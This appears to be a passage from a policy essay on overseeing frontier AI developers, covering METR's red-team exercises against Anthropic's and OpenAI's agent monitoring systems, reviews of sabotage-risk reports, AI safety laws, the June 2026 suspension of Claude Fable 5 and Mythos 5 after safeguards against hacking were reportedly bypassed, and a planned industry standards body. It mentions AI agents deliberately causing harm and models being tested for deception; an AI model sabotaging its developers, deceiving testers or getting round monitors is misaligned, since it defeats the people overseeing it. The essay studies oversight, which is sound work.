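AI companies have started letting outsiders work inside them for short periods. METR (2026) lists two such exercises. In the first, published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents. In the second, published in October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR was able to say so publicly.

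Evaluators have also read documents that companies don't publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR drew on this evidence again when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR published both its original and updated reviews of the Risk Report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated one. The review therefore seems to have affected what Anthropic told the public, but it came out in May, about three months after the model went on sale.

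Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a wider study of the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR (2026) gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR made public, but they did not otherwise control what it wrote. This is a sensible compromise, though a company could still prevent METR from publishing any evidence for an alarming conclusion.

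METR's funding creates less of a conflict of interest than the old system in Gujarat, where industrial plants paid their own auditors. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies, so a harsh report wouldn't lose it a fee, though it has used free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026.

But METR could lose its access as a result. Each company decides whether to invite it back, and an evaluator that can't get into the leading companies has little to evaluate. The dismissals at OpenAI in October may also make employees more guarded with outsiders. This pressure hasn't stopped METR from publishing plenty of unwelcome findings, but the companies have the kind of power over it that factories in Gujarat lost over their auditors under the reformed system.

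The Accord's auditors may have a worse problem, since the companies will presumably pick them and pay them directly. The AI companies could pay into a common fund and let a public agency assign the auditors. A second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI companies, whose internal systems take months to understand.

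Some of this would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but very few organisations can test a frontier model well, so there would be fewer auditors to assign at random. Companies would also worry about an auditor who had just spent a year inside a rival. The biggest difference is that two teams testing a model for deception may honestly disagree, whereas two engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Such disagreement makes it hard to reward accuracy or catch a lenient auditor.

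### Laws that turn a company's rules into duties

Several laws already resemble parts of enforced self-regulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following a code of practice that calls for writing and applying a safety framework.

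| Law | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

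In the invented example, the company saved $0.5bn by ignoring its oversight body, which is 500 times a $1m penalty. The European fine comes closer to matching that saving. A company with a turnover of $50bn could owe up to $1.5bn, but if it had a one-in-four chance of paying, the average cost would be $375m, which is less than the saving. European officials can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than the fine.

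None of these laws makes overruling an in-house body an offence in itself. But a company could use SB 53 to give its body more protection. If its published framework required the body's approval before any model release, releasing a model without that approval would break state law. Companies have little incentive to write this down. Google DeepMind's framework names no decision-maker, and Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can also amend its framework, though in California it must publish and justify the change.

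Illinois's audit law goes beyond disclosure by requiring outside audits. As with the audits legally required of Gujarat's factories, the law's value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to adopt a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state rules into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A national law would reach companies that state officials may struggle to supervise. But it could weaken oversight if Congress copied the states' small fines and stopped the states from raising them.

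Courts can order a company to change its conduct, which a fine can't do, and hold it in contempt if it refuses. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already gives a court a role in disputes over the SSC, and the state is seeking an injunction in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. But a case can take years, and a judge who has to decide whether a model is safe will rely on the same few experts as everyone else.

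### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed it could act much faster than a court. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected customers. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for everyone that day.

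The US government's order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone else instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Reports that the government suspended the models are therefore slightly simplified. The law firm calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

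The government was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a trusted partner had found a way to do so. It added that CNN had identified the partner as Amazon, which is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. According to Anthropic, the weakness had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it test the safeguards before launch. Anthropic argued that applying the same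 standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious use, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed in the models. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according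 to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The order shows that a government can, within hours, overrule a company's decision to release a model and seriously harm the company by doing so. It did much less to strengthen the people inside Anthropic who check its models. A penalty supports an oversight body only if ignoring the body makes the penalty more likely. Anthropic had tested Fable extensively with outsiders, including the government itself, and lost access to its market anyway. If careful companies are as likely to face a sudden ban as careless ones, the threat of a ban gives companies no reason to listen to their overseers.

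Officials may have been right about the weakness and may have known things they couldn't share with Anthropic. They could still announce a policy that would help in-house bodies. For example, the government could promise to investigate any release a company's safety committee opposed, and to give the company time to fix a problem if the committee had approved the release on good evidence.

### A standards body run by the companies

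Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

A shared standard could reduce the business a company loses to rivals when it delays a release, a problem no in-house body can solve alone. In the invented example, a delay cost $3bn instead of $1bn because a rival took $2bn of business. If rivals had to meet the same standard before releasing a similar model, the company would keep much of that $2bn, and each company's overseers would find it easier to ask for more time.

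The charge against SAFA is that it would serve as a cartel. Three of the strongest companies in the market would decide together when a product is fit to sell, and they could choose tests that they had already passed and that a smaller rival couldn't afford. They could also agree to slow down when it suited them and present this as caution. Both the benefit and the danger of SAFA come from reduced competition, which would make it easier for the companies to delay releases.

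Companies have abused technical standards in this way before. In the 1970s an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The committee issued a letter suggesting that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and the executive's company used it to win customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it was a nonprofit and most of its volunteers had done nothing wrong.

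It is too early to say whether SAFA would behave like this, and setting standards together is often legal and useful. The companies could reduce the risk by publishing the tests, admitting any developer that passes them, and not discussing prices or customers. Even then, SAFA might be too weak. Meta and xAI are not among the three founders, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did little to improve its members' conduct when nobody checked or punished them.

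The system for regulating American stockbrokers deals with both problems. Brokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and those who deal with the public generally have to join. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its punishments. This is fairly close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have left out the government oversight.
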